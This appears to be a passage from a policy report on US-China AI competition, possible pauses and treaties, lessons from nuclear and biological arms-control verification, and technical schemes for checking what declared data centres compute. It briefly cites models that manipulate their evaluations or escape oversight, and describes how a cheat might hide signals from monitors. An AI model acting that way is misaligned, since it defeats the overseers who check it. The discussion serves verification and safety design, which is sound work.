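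Pressure in the other direction comes mainly from Democrats. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been before Congress since September. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. A ban will probably have to wait, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

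A ban in one country is directly open to Johnson's objection, since it binds the companies that are ahead and leaves their foreign competitors free. Its supporters can answer that superintelligence would be dangerous to whoever built it, so America would lose nothing worth having. They can also say that a country that has bound itself by law is better placed to ask others to do the same. But the Chinese government would still want to know that no American agency was continuing in secret, and a statute that binds only private companies would not assure it of that.

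Restraint has some public support. Most Americans in the poll published with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence wanted to delay superintelligence, but the result doesn't show how many would still want a delay if China went ahead. Midterm voters in both parties also opposed unlimited growth of data centres, though KJZZ attributes criticism of the centres to noise and environmental damage. Such opposition to data centres could slow American AI without making it safer, and Trump asked communities not to "shut them off".

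In China, the visible pressure comes from scientists. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". His words and Xi's suggest that Chinese leaders have heard the argument that racing might destroy the winner, but they don't show how Xi weighs that danger against falling further behind.

### Whether a lead buys time

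Amodei's third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments, assumes that democracies first secure a large lead. He wants the lead to provide "breathing room", so that a company well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. The plan's advantage is that it doesn't depend on Chinese consent, since democracies would still have their lead if the talks failed.

However, the American lead allows only a short delay. Suppose that American models are *L* months ahead and that both countries have been advancing at the same speed. If American companies slow to a fraction *r* of that speed and Chinese companies do not slow down, the lead runs out after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. By then the Americans have made progress that would normally have taken *rL*/(1 − *r*) months. The difference, which is the extra time gained for safety work, is *L* months whatever *r* is. A nine-month lead therefore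 gives nine extra months, whether the companies stop completely for nine months or work at half speed for eighteen. A lead of 6 to 12 months would give at most a year, the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

Export controls could increase the length of delay available to the Americans. If the controls held Chinese progress to 80 per cent of its earlier speed, the Americans would gain another fifth of a month for every month that passed. Over two years, a nine-month lead would then allow a delay of nearly 14 months. Chinese companies might also slow down even without controls if they had fewer new American models to distil. This is the best argument for Amodei's order of steps and explains why he supports measures that Beijing resents.

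But a wider capability gap does not necessarily make the race safer if resentment of the chip controls makes the laggard dread defeat more. In the public-knowledge case of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, so a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. If controls double both the gap and the enmity, the safety level is still 0.5. Nobody can measure these quantities for two real states, so the model can't be used to judge whether the chip controls have helped on balance.

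Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for the H200s that the United States allows, and attributed this to China's effort to produce its own. Trump acknowledged the problem when he said that if America did not sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves". Chips made entirely in China would leave no record with an American or Taiwanese supplier, so controls that gain time now could make a later agreement harder to verify.

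### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman starts from the opposite assumption, that no lead will make it safe for one side to pace itself while the other runs at full speed. Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. She argues that the two governments don't need to agree on values or on a speed limit, because neither gains if it loses control of a system that can copy itself, escape oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

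Her proposal is to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or pause when the signs appear. The signs could include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in computing power;
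- methods of development that leave people less able to see what a system is doing.

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating has to be detectable enough, and costly enough, that complying is the better choice.

The two-state game supports her on the main point, since good inspection let a state comply with very little trust in its partner. But that result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, as someone who believes Trump's slogan might put it, inspectors who catch 80 per cent of cheats are good enough only if the state thinks its partner has at least a one in two chance of being honest, up from one in eight. If inspectors catch 90 per cent, the required chance falls to about one in twelve. A pact can therefore work with little trust, provided its inspections are better than any the two governments have discussed.

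Her warning signs would be hard to inspect, since only the unusual growth in computing power might be visible from outside. An inspector would need access to a company's internal records to find out how much research is being done by AI. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, had to publish without most of its best evidence. China would have to give similar access to people the United States trusts.

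The brakes would also affect the two countries unequally. The leader would reach any fixed level of capability first and have to stop there while the follower caught up. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, American companies would wait about that long for Chinese companies to draw level. A proportional slowdown on both sides would instead preserve the American lead. China therefore has less reason to object to Wagman's plan than to Amodei's, while the United States has more if it is serious about staying ahead.

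### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that any cooperation is complicated because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

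The record so far mostly supports him. Two and a half years of contact have produced one sentence on nuclear weapons, a promise to talk, and a channel whose purpose nobody has defined. The specialists closest to the talks also have modest hopes. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials, and suggests shared cybersecurity practices and cooperation against terrorist misuse. Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute in Beijing, also puts misuse by non-state actors first, and suggests that each government might list kinds of AI-enabled hacking it regards as unacceptable. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is less ambitious. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This needs no verification, but it would slow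 a country down only if its leaders already thought the danger justified a delay.

McGuire's limit may change, however. Within eight weeks, Trump went from refusing brakes on AI to announcing joint guardrails with China. Over the same period, outages in American computer systems became a political problem for him. If frightening incidents can change a president's position that much, a worse incident might make both governments willing to discuss measures they now reject.

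Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers discuss how to avoid collisions between ships and aircraft. Beijing called off the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in 2024, and the agreement's working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. The talks have outlasted bad relations, but an AI incident channel that either side can suspend in protest could be closed during the crisis it was built for.

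The maritime talks also concern conduct that each navy can watch for itself, and they don't limit how many ships either can build. Even on such matters, the governments move slowly. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that it was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

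## Secret weapons programmes under treaties: the Soviet Union and Iraq

States have secretly broken arms treaties before. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it belonged to a treaty banning such weapons. Iraq worked towards a nuclear bomb at a site that international inspectors visited regularly. Yet American and Soviet inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 2,000 nuclear missiles without serious trouble. Much of the difference came from what inspectors could count and where they could go.

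### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. That July, Britain had proposed a draft treaty to ban them worldwide. The Soviet Union first opposed the idea but accepted it in 1971, and the two superpowers settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). States began signing the Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

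Soviet leaders had already decided to break the treaty. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants stood in reserve, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

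Most of the facilities had a civilian cover. Only five were military, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, while nearly 50 institutes and plants worked under the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, or Biopreparat, which outwardly made medicines and vaccines. The cover was partly genuine, since about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes while the other half developed weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. A visitor would have seen the tanks and freeze-dryers that any vaccine maker needs.

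Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Soviet leaders were willing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention but had reasons not to keep it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the programme's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have seen weapons as the way to get money for it. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The documents remain secret, so this account relies heavily on interviews with scientists who were not senior enough to know how the leadership reached its decision.

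Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and in August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister tour a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre. He complained of the visit's "superficiality". The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that American weapons work was continuing, although well-placed intelligence officers must have known that it had ended. Some of the scientists thought the claim was a crude appeal to patriotism.

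American agencies had made the suspicion easier to believe. Until mid-1971, they used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas blamed the deception for at least some of the Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. Either way, a real American halt, with reporters present, had not convinced the Soviet Union or deprived its generals of an excuse. A state that stopped AI development on its own would probably be disbelieved too.

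### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the failed protocol

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect the site. It could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line.

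Western intelligence did little better with the programme as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that Western intelligence's knowledge in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. He and later defectors revealed that Biopreparat's civilian institutes were using genetic engineering to make more effective weapons.

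Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 Western leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted to it in 1992 and promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military biological facilities, but talks about the details broke down in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to denying that there had ever been an offensive programme.

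From 1995 the Convention's members tried to add the missing inspections through a protocol that would require states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Both objections have some force in biology, because a weapons laboratory needs mostly the same things as a vaccine laboratory, and its staff can sterilise the tanks before visitors arrive. But without the protocol, other states could do no more about Russia's closed laboratories than they could about Sverdlovsk.

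### Iraq's bomb programme beside the inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. To check that they keep this promise, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has each state report how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors verify the report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the original inspection agreements covered known facilities and gave inspectors very little power to look for unknown ones.

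Inspectors came to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and they found it in order. They had no right to enter other buildings on the site, and Iraq exploited this by having its scientists learn there how to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the uranium-235 that a bomb needs. Iraq was also building enrichment plants elsewhere. Its main method separated uranium with giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done in the 1940s. Other countries had long ago abandoned this method as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for it. A covert AI project might likewise use outdated equipment that nobody was tracking.

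After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered most of the nuclear programme within months. Iraq had come close to making a bomb. The governments that designed the system in the early 1970s had deliberately limited the agency's powers to protect their sovereignty, and according to experts whom Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under these agreements without the agency noticing.

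The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, almost any other place in the country. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material, which are hard to clean away completely.

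No state bound by the Protocol is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material. The closest case is Iran, where swabs from three suspect sites revealed uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. But Baker calls the Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. The agency still relies on national intelligence services for tips on where to look, and it reaches conclusions slowly. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear activity.

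### Eight kilograms of plutonium

At declared sites the agency can set a precise goal because it is measuring a substance. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect the loss of that much before a state could make it into a weapon, so they check material monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how much processing it would still need. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

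They can reach that figure without measuring everything precisely. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg could empty 4 cans, and inspectors would have to check 44 cans at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But a quick weighing is enough to spot an empty can, so inspectors can check all 100. The thief could instead take 100 g from each of 80 cans. Only a careful measurement would reveal such a small loss, but inspectors would need to measure just 2 cans at random for a 96 per cent chance of finding one that had been tampered with. Inspectors therefore make rough checks of many containers and precise ones of a few.

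Critics of the standard argue that a skilled designer could build a bomb with an eighth to a half of these quantities, and that modern enrichment is faster than the inspection schedule allows for.

The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be an amount of computing. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A cheat could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 2,900 chips for 1,000 days, so inspectors would need to visit the bigger installation more often. Physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits, but the number of chip-days needed to reach a given capability falls as training methods improve. Inspectors would therefore have to keep revising the significant quantity, using disputed estimates of algorithmic progress.

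*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will do harm. This is a good reason for a treaty to limit compute, which inspectors can measure, although it is unclear how well the amount of compute indicates the danger.

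### Why missiles were countable

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START I, signed in 1991, limited the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers and their warheads, counting a set number of warheads for each type of missile or bomber. Both sides had to list where each of these weapons was. Inspectors then visited declared sites, mostly to count missiles and measure them with simple tools such as tape measures. The INF Treaty, START I and its successor New START set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections.

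A detailed list makes lying risky even when inspectors see only a few sites. Inspectors would have to visit most of a government's bases to disprove a national total, but if the government gives a number for each base, one visit can show that the list is false.

Missiles also suit this kind of checking. They are large, come from a few factories and have almost no civilian use. Each type has known dimensions, and some treaties also used serial numbers. A state that develops a new missile has to test it in flight, where foreign radar can track it. The treaties made checking easier by forbidding the parties to jam each other's satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets.

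About 30 INF monitors lived beside each of the missile factories in Russia and Utah, but they never went inside. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, because it detected the violation. He adds that neither country is thought to have tried the worst possible violation, a large hidden arsenal, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked against one.

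Verification depended heavily on detailed treaty terms, which the Moscow Treaty of 2002 lacked. The treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* notes that it was under two pages long, did not define a warhead and contained no verification measures. In practice each side relied on the START inspectors for information. Even a good verification system needs the host state's continuing consent. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

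### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to inspection, which is puzzling if inspection works, because both sides of an arms race would save money by stopping. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states hold back because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the inspected state. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting in enough inspectors.

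In their model, one state can arm and another can monitor it. A deal needs enough monitoring to make secret arming unprofitable, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learns to attack or arm itself. If inspections revealed no secrets, some workable deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat. A state that cheats gains nothing over an open arms race if its rival finds out at once, and both sides save the cost of arming if neither cheats.

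The two-state game from earlier shows how the two requirements can conflict. In that game, an agreement needs a detection probability *d* of at least 1/3. Suppose inspections also leak secrets, so that the inspecting state could break the agreement and get 1 + 4*d* instead of the 1 it would get in an ordinary race. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the other state is safe only if *d* is at most 1/2. Any *d* between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore works. But if racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *d* must be at least 7/9, and no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe. A deal would then require inspection methods that leak at least 36 per cent less for the same chance of detection.

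Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. To be sure he had no banned weapons, inspectors had to search his palaces and question the security office that guarded his life and had hidden the earlier programmes. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that did not exist.

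Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them, whereas a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want inspectors to learn how few military supplies it had.

The INF talks show that negotiators can sometimes get around the problem. The Americans first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final treaty provided less certainty about compliance but better protected each side's secrets. At the one Soviet factory that American monitors watched, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

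In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues instead that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the present order while the United States wants to preserve it. The Soviet Union of 1972 is a difficult case for this view. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would build up its forces behind a show of cooperation and turn more aggressive in the mid-1980s. In the spring of 1972 his government signed both the Biological Weapons Convention and the first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. It broke the biological treaty on an enormous scale, but broadly kept to the missile limits, which American satellites could check. Satellites later spotted a Soviet radar station that violated the missile defence treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the station.

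The comparison is imperfect because the missile agreements also allowed Brezhnev to keep a very large arsenal. Still, it suggests that a hostile government's behaviour depends partly on what others can see. The American government's stated aim of staying ahead of China therefore doesn't rule out a treaty on AI, but each side would need its own means of detecting violations.

### AI compared with plutonium and anthrax

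Supporters of an AI treaty usually compare AI to nuclear weapons, but the Soviet case suggests that biological weapons are the better comparison. Each comparison fits a different part of AI development.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical bottleneck** | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Nothing comparably scarce | Advanced chips, for now |
| **Civilian use** | Electricity and medicine | Vaccines and drugs, from much the same equipment | Most kinds of office work and research, on the same chips |
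| **Ease of copying** | Each bomb needs new material | A small sample grows into a stock | Copying a trained model takes little time or money |
| **Visibility** | Large plants and radioactive traces | Small buildings that look ordinary | Large data centres, but no outward sign of what the chips are computing |
| **Time from cheating to advantage** | Usually years | Up to a year for a large stock | Perhaps months |
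| **Danger to the cheater** | Small before use | Local accidents | Possibly the loss of the whole country |

Until training is finished, AI is more like nuclear material, because inspectors can count the scarce chips it needs as they count missiles or cans of plutonium. Baker argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly all governments have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles, so it shouldn't be impossible to ask states where their data centres are. Verification also looks affordable. The nuclear agency spent about $150 million on it in 2022, roughly the price of the chip time for the 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example.

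Baker's optimism depends on two conditions. Developers must first have a secure and affordable way to let inspectors check chips without exposing data or software, and governments should start early with a limited system that they can expand. The first condition has not been met. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six possible layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but found that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies involved.

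As in biology, the same equipment in AI can serve civilian and forbidden purposes. The chips that train a forbidden model can also run a hospital's software, much as Biopreparat could make vaccines and weapons with the same tanks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. One solution is to ban both uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars. They would not have had to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, but they would have lost the enormous benefits of civilian vehicles. A halt on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would likewise spare inspectors from having to judge a developer's intentions, but everyone would give up the benefits of better models.

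A trained model is also more like a culture of anthrax than a store of plutonium. If inspectors seize a state's plutonium, the state can't build a bomb until it makes more. If they seize its chips after a training run, the state may still have the model on a disk and can run it on other chips. To enforce an agreement on training, inspectors therefore have to catch a run before it ends.

Neither comparison captures how much a state that cheats might endanger itself. Accidents in the Soviet weapons programme killed people but never threatened the state. In 1937 a weapons scientist unknowingly caught plague in an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. The authorities responded by moving his institute further from the capital. The programme also continued after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. A government that expects to lose control of its own AGI has a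 reason for restraint that Brezhnev lacked, but the Soviet record suggests that governments are unlikely to learn to expect this from small accidents.

Nuclear verification has also had time that AI verification may not have. The agency's shortest routine inspection interval is one month, so if a 100-day training run began just after a visit, the next visit would leave only about 70 days to respond. More than two years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission. Inspectors got their stronger powers only after Iraq had deceived them, but this was still in time because a war had exposed the programme before Iraq had a bomb. If a secret AI project can give its owner a decisive lead, it may be too late to correct even the first failure of inspection.

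## Checking what declared data centres compute

Suppose a state signs an agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and says that the chips only run existing models for customers. A rival state wants to check this, but the data centre's owner won't show the rival's inspectors the models' weights, the code or the customers' data. The agreement allows the chips to run around the clock, so the inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing, not just whether they are in use.

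Baker and colleagues divide this task into separate checks. Inspectors must establish that the declared work was done as described, that it complied with the rules, and that the chips did no other large job in the meantime. They must also establish that the state has no hidden data centre, which calls for different methods. A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

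### Shavit's logs, inspections and reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how such a check could work. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) His plan relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An owner can therefore hand over a hash today and later prove that a file is the original, without revealing the file before then.

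The plan has four steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot, and the chip stores its hash where the owner can't alter it.
2. For every model it trains, the owner keeps a transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. The inspectors receive only hashes of these.
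3. The inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the owner has. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The owner has to explain every hash by producing the matching snapshot and transcript. Computers that both sides trust then rerun parts of the transcript to test whether it is genuine.

A state that only runs existing models should find this fairly easy. Running a model does not change its weights, so every snapshot should match part of a model on the declared list. If a snapshot does not match, the owner must show where the unknown weights came from. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

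Shavit acknowledges gaps in the plan. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for the built-in software to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found such a way.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of the 100,000 chips instead of all of them. Suppose that a violation used 1 per cent of the chips, and that inspecting any one of those would reveal it. A random inspection then misses the violation with probability 0.99, and *n* inspections all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips involved, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which means 299 inspections. This number depends on the share of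 chips involved and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so 299 inspections would also be enough for a million chips if the violation used 1 per cent of them.

Inspections may be less reliable than that. Shavit suggests that each chip take a snapshot at random times, once every ten days on average. A chip would then have a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of taking at least one in 30 days, which would raise the number of inspections needed only to 314. If inspectors recognised a violation on just half of the chips involved, they would need 598 inspections.

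One per cent is a strict standard for this data centre. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 1,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, far below the threshold. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 29,000 chips over the same period, and nine random inspections would probably find at least one of them. But governments would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve, and a forbidden run would then need fewer chips.

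| Time since the agreement | Chips needed for a forbidden run of 100 days | Share of the data centre | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 29,000 | 29% | 9 |
| **Two years, methods improving 3x a year** | 3,200 | 3.2% | 92 |
| **Two years, methods improving 16x a year** | 110 | 0.11% | about 2,700 |

A cheat would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would have more time to draw samples. Spreading the run over several owners' data centres would help more, since each site would have a smaller share of the chips involved. To counter this, Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single pool. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the best of 2023. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector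 examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The estimate is probably too low now. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a study that Baker and colleagues cite. Shavit's guarantee also covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold does not prove the owner crossed it. Governments could allow for this by setting the threshold at half the size of the runs they want to prevent.

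### Rerunning the work in private

A hash shows that the owner has not changed a transcript since handing over the hash, but the transcript may have been false from the start. Repeating the entire training run would show whether it was, but would take as much compute as the original. Inspectors can instead rerun single segments, starting from one saved copy of the weights, training on the listed data and checking whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The match may not be exact, because tiny rounding differences build up. If 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments were false, rerunning about 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one and would use 6 per cent of the original compute.

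However, researchers have constructed false transcripts that pass tests of this kind. A state would be harder to catch than the cheats those researchers considered, because it would know the true transcript and might use twice the compute of the original run to hide it. Shavit left the design of a provably secure test as an open problem. He suggested that owners hand over hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will record. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, so that a cheat would have to commit to a false transcript without knowing every test it must pass.

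Both sides need a place where they can trust the rerun. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "mutually verified data centre" for such private computations. It would work with verification devices that are installed in ordinary data centres and do nothing except help to check compliance. To check declared work, the devices would collect evidence of what the chips did, and the shared centre would rerun a selection of that work.

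Baker and colleagues explain how the two sides could divide control of such a place. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the calculation. The owner controls the room around them, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and lets out only a short result, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside. If the result is just "pass" or "fail", even a test designed to steal secrets can reveal very little. To check that a data centre served customers as declared, the computers could rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers with those the customers received, without any inspector having to read the requests.

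### Security features inside the chips

Reruns can confirm the declared work, but they can't show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that would fill this gap, and ideally each could detect a violation on its own. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power.

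Several imperfect layers of verification can combine into a good system. If two layers each detect 60 per cent of violations and fail independently, together they detect 84 per cent. That exceeds the 78 per cent required in the two-state game when racing alone was worth 10. The benefit disappears if a single flaw defeats both layers, so they should share as little equipment as possible.

The chips could provide the most direct evidence. Many already have some form of secure boot, a feature meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of which code and data produced each model or answer. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all approved, without seeing each other's data. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the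 non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests.

The weakness of this layer is that the party being checked owns the chips that provide the evidence. The owner has unlimited physical access to them, and chip designers usually care more about speed than security. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Engineers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Software approval is a further problem between the United States and China, because the chip's designer normally approves it. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust software approved by Nvidia, and American officials would have the same reason to distrust software approved by Huawei.

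One way round this is to put the security features next to the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a secure processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it may communicate with. The processor's case could destroy the chip if somebody tried to open it. The processor could also be set to block forbidden work, so that it enforced the rules as well as checking compliance. An owner would then worry that a foreign government might shut down its data centre in a dispute. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action as a possible safeguard.

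### Recording what passes through the cables

Inspectors can also monitor a data centre at its boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for every cable that connects the chips to the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data that enter and leave and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the owner stores the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a sealed facility, where rerunning the declared work shows whether it accounts for the data. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

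The owner might try to hide messages in the way it sends data, for example in the pauses between packets. The gateway therefore holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely.

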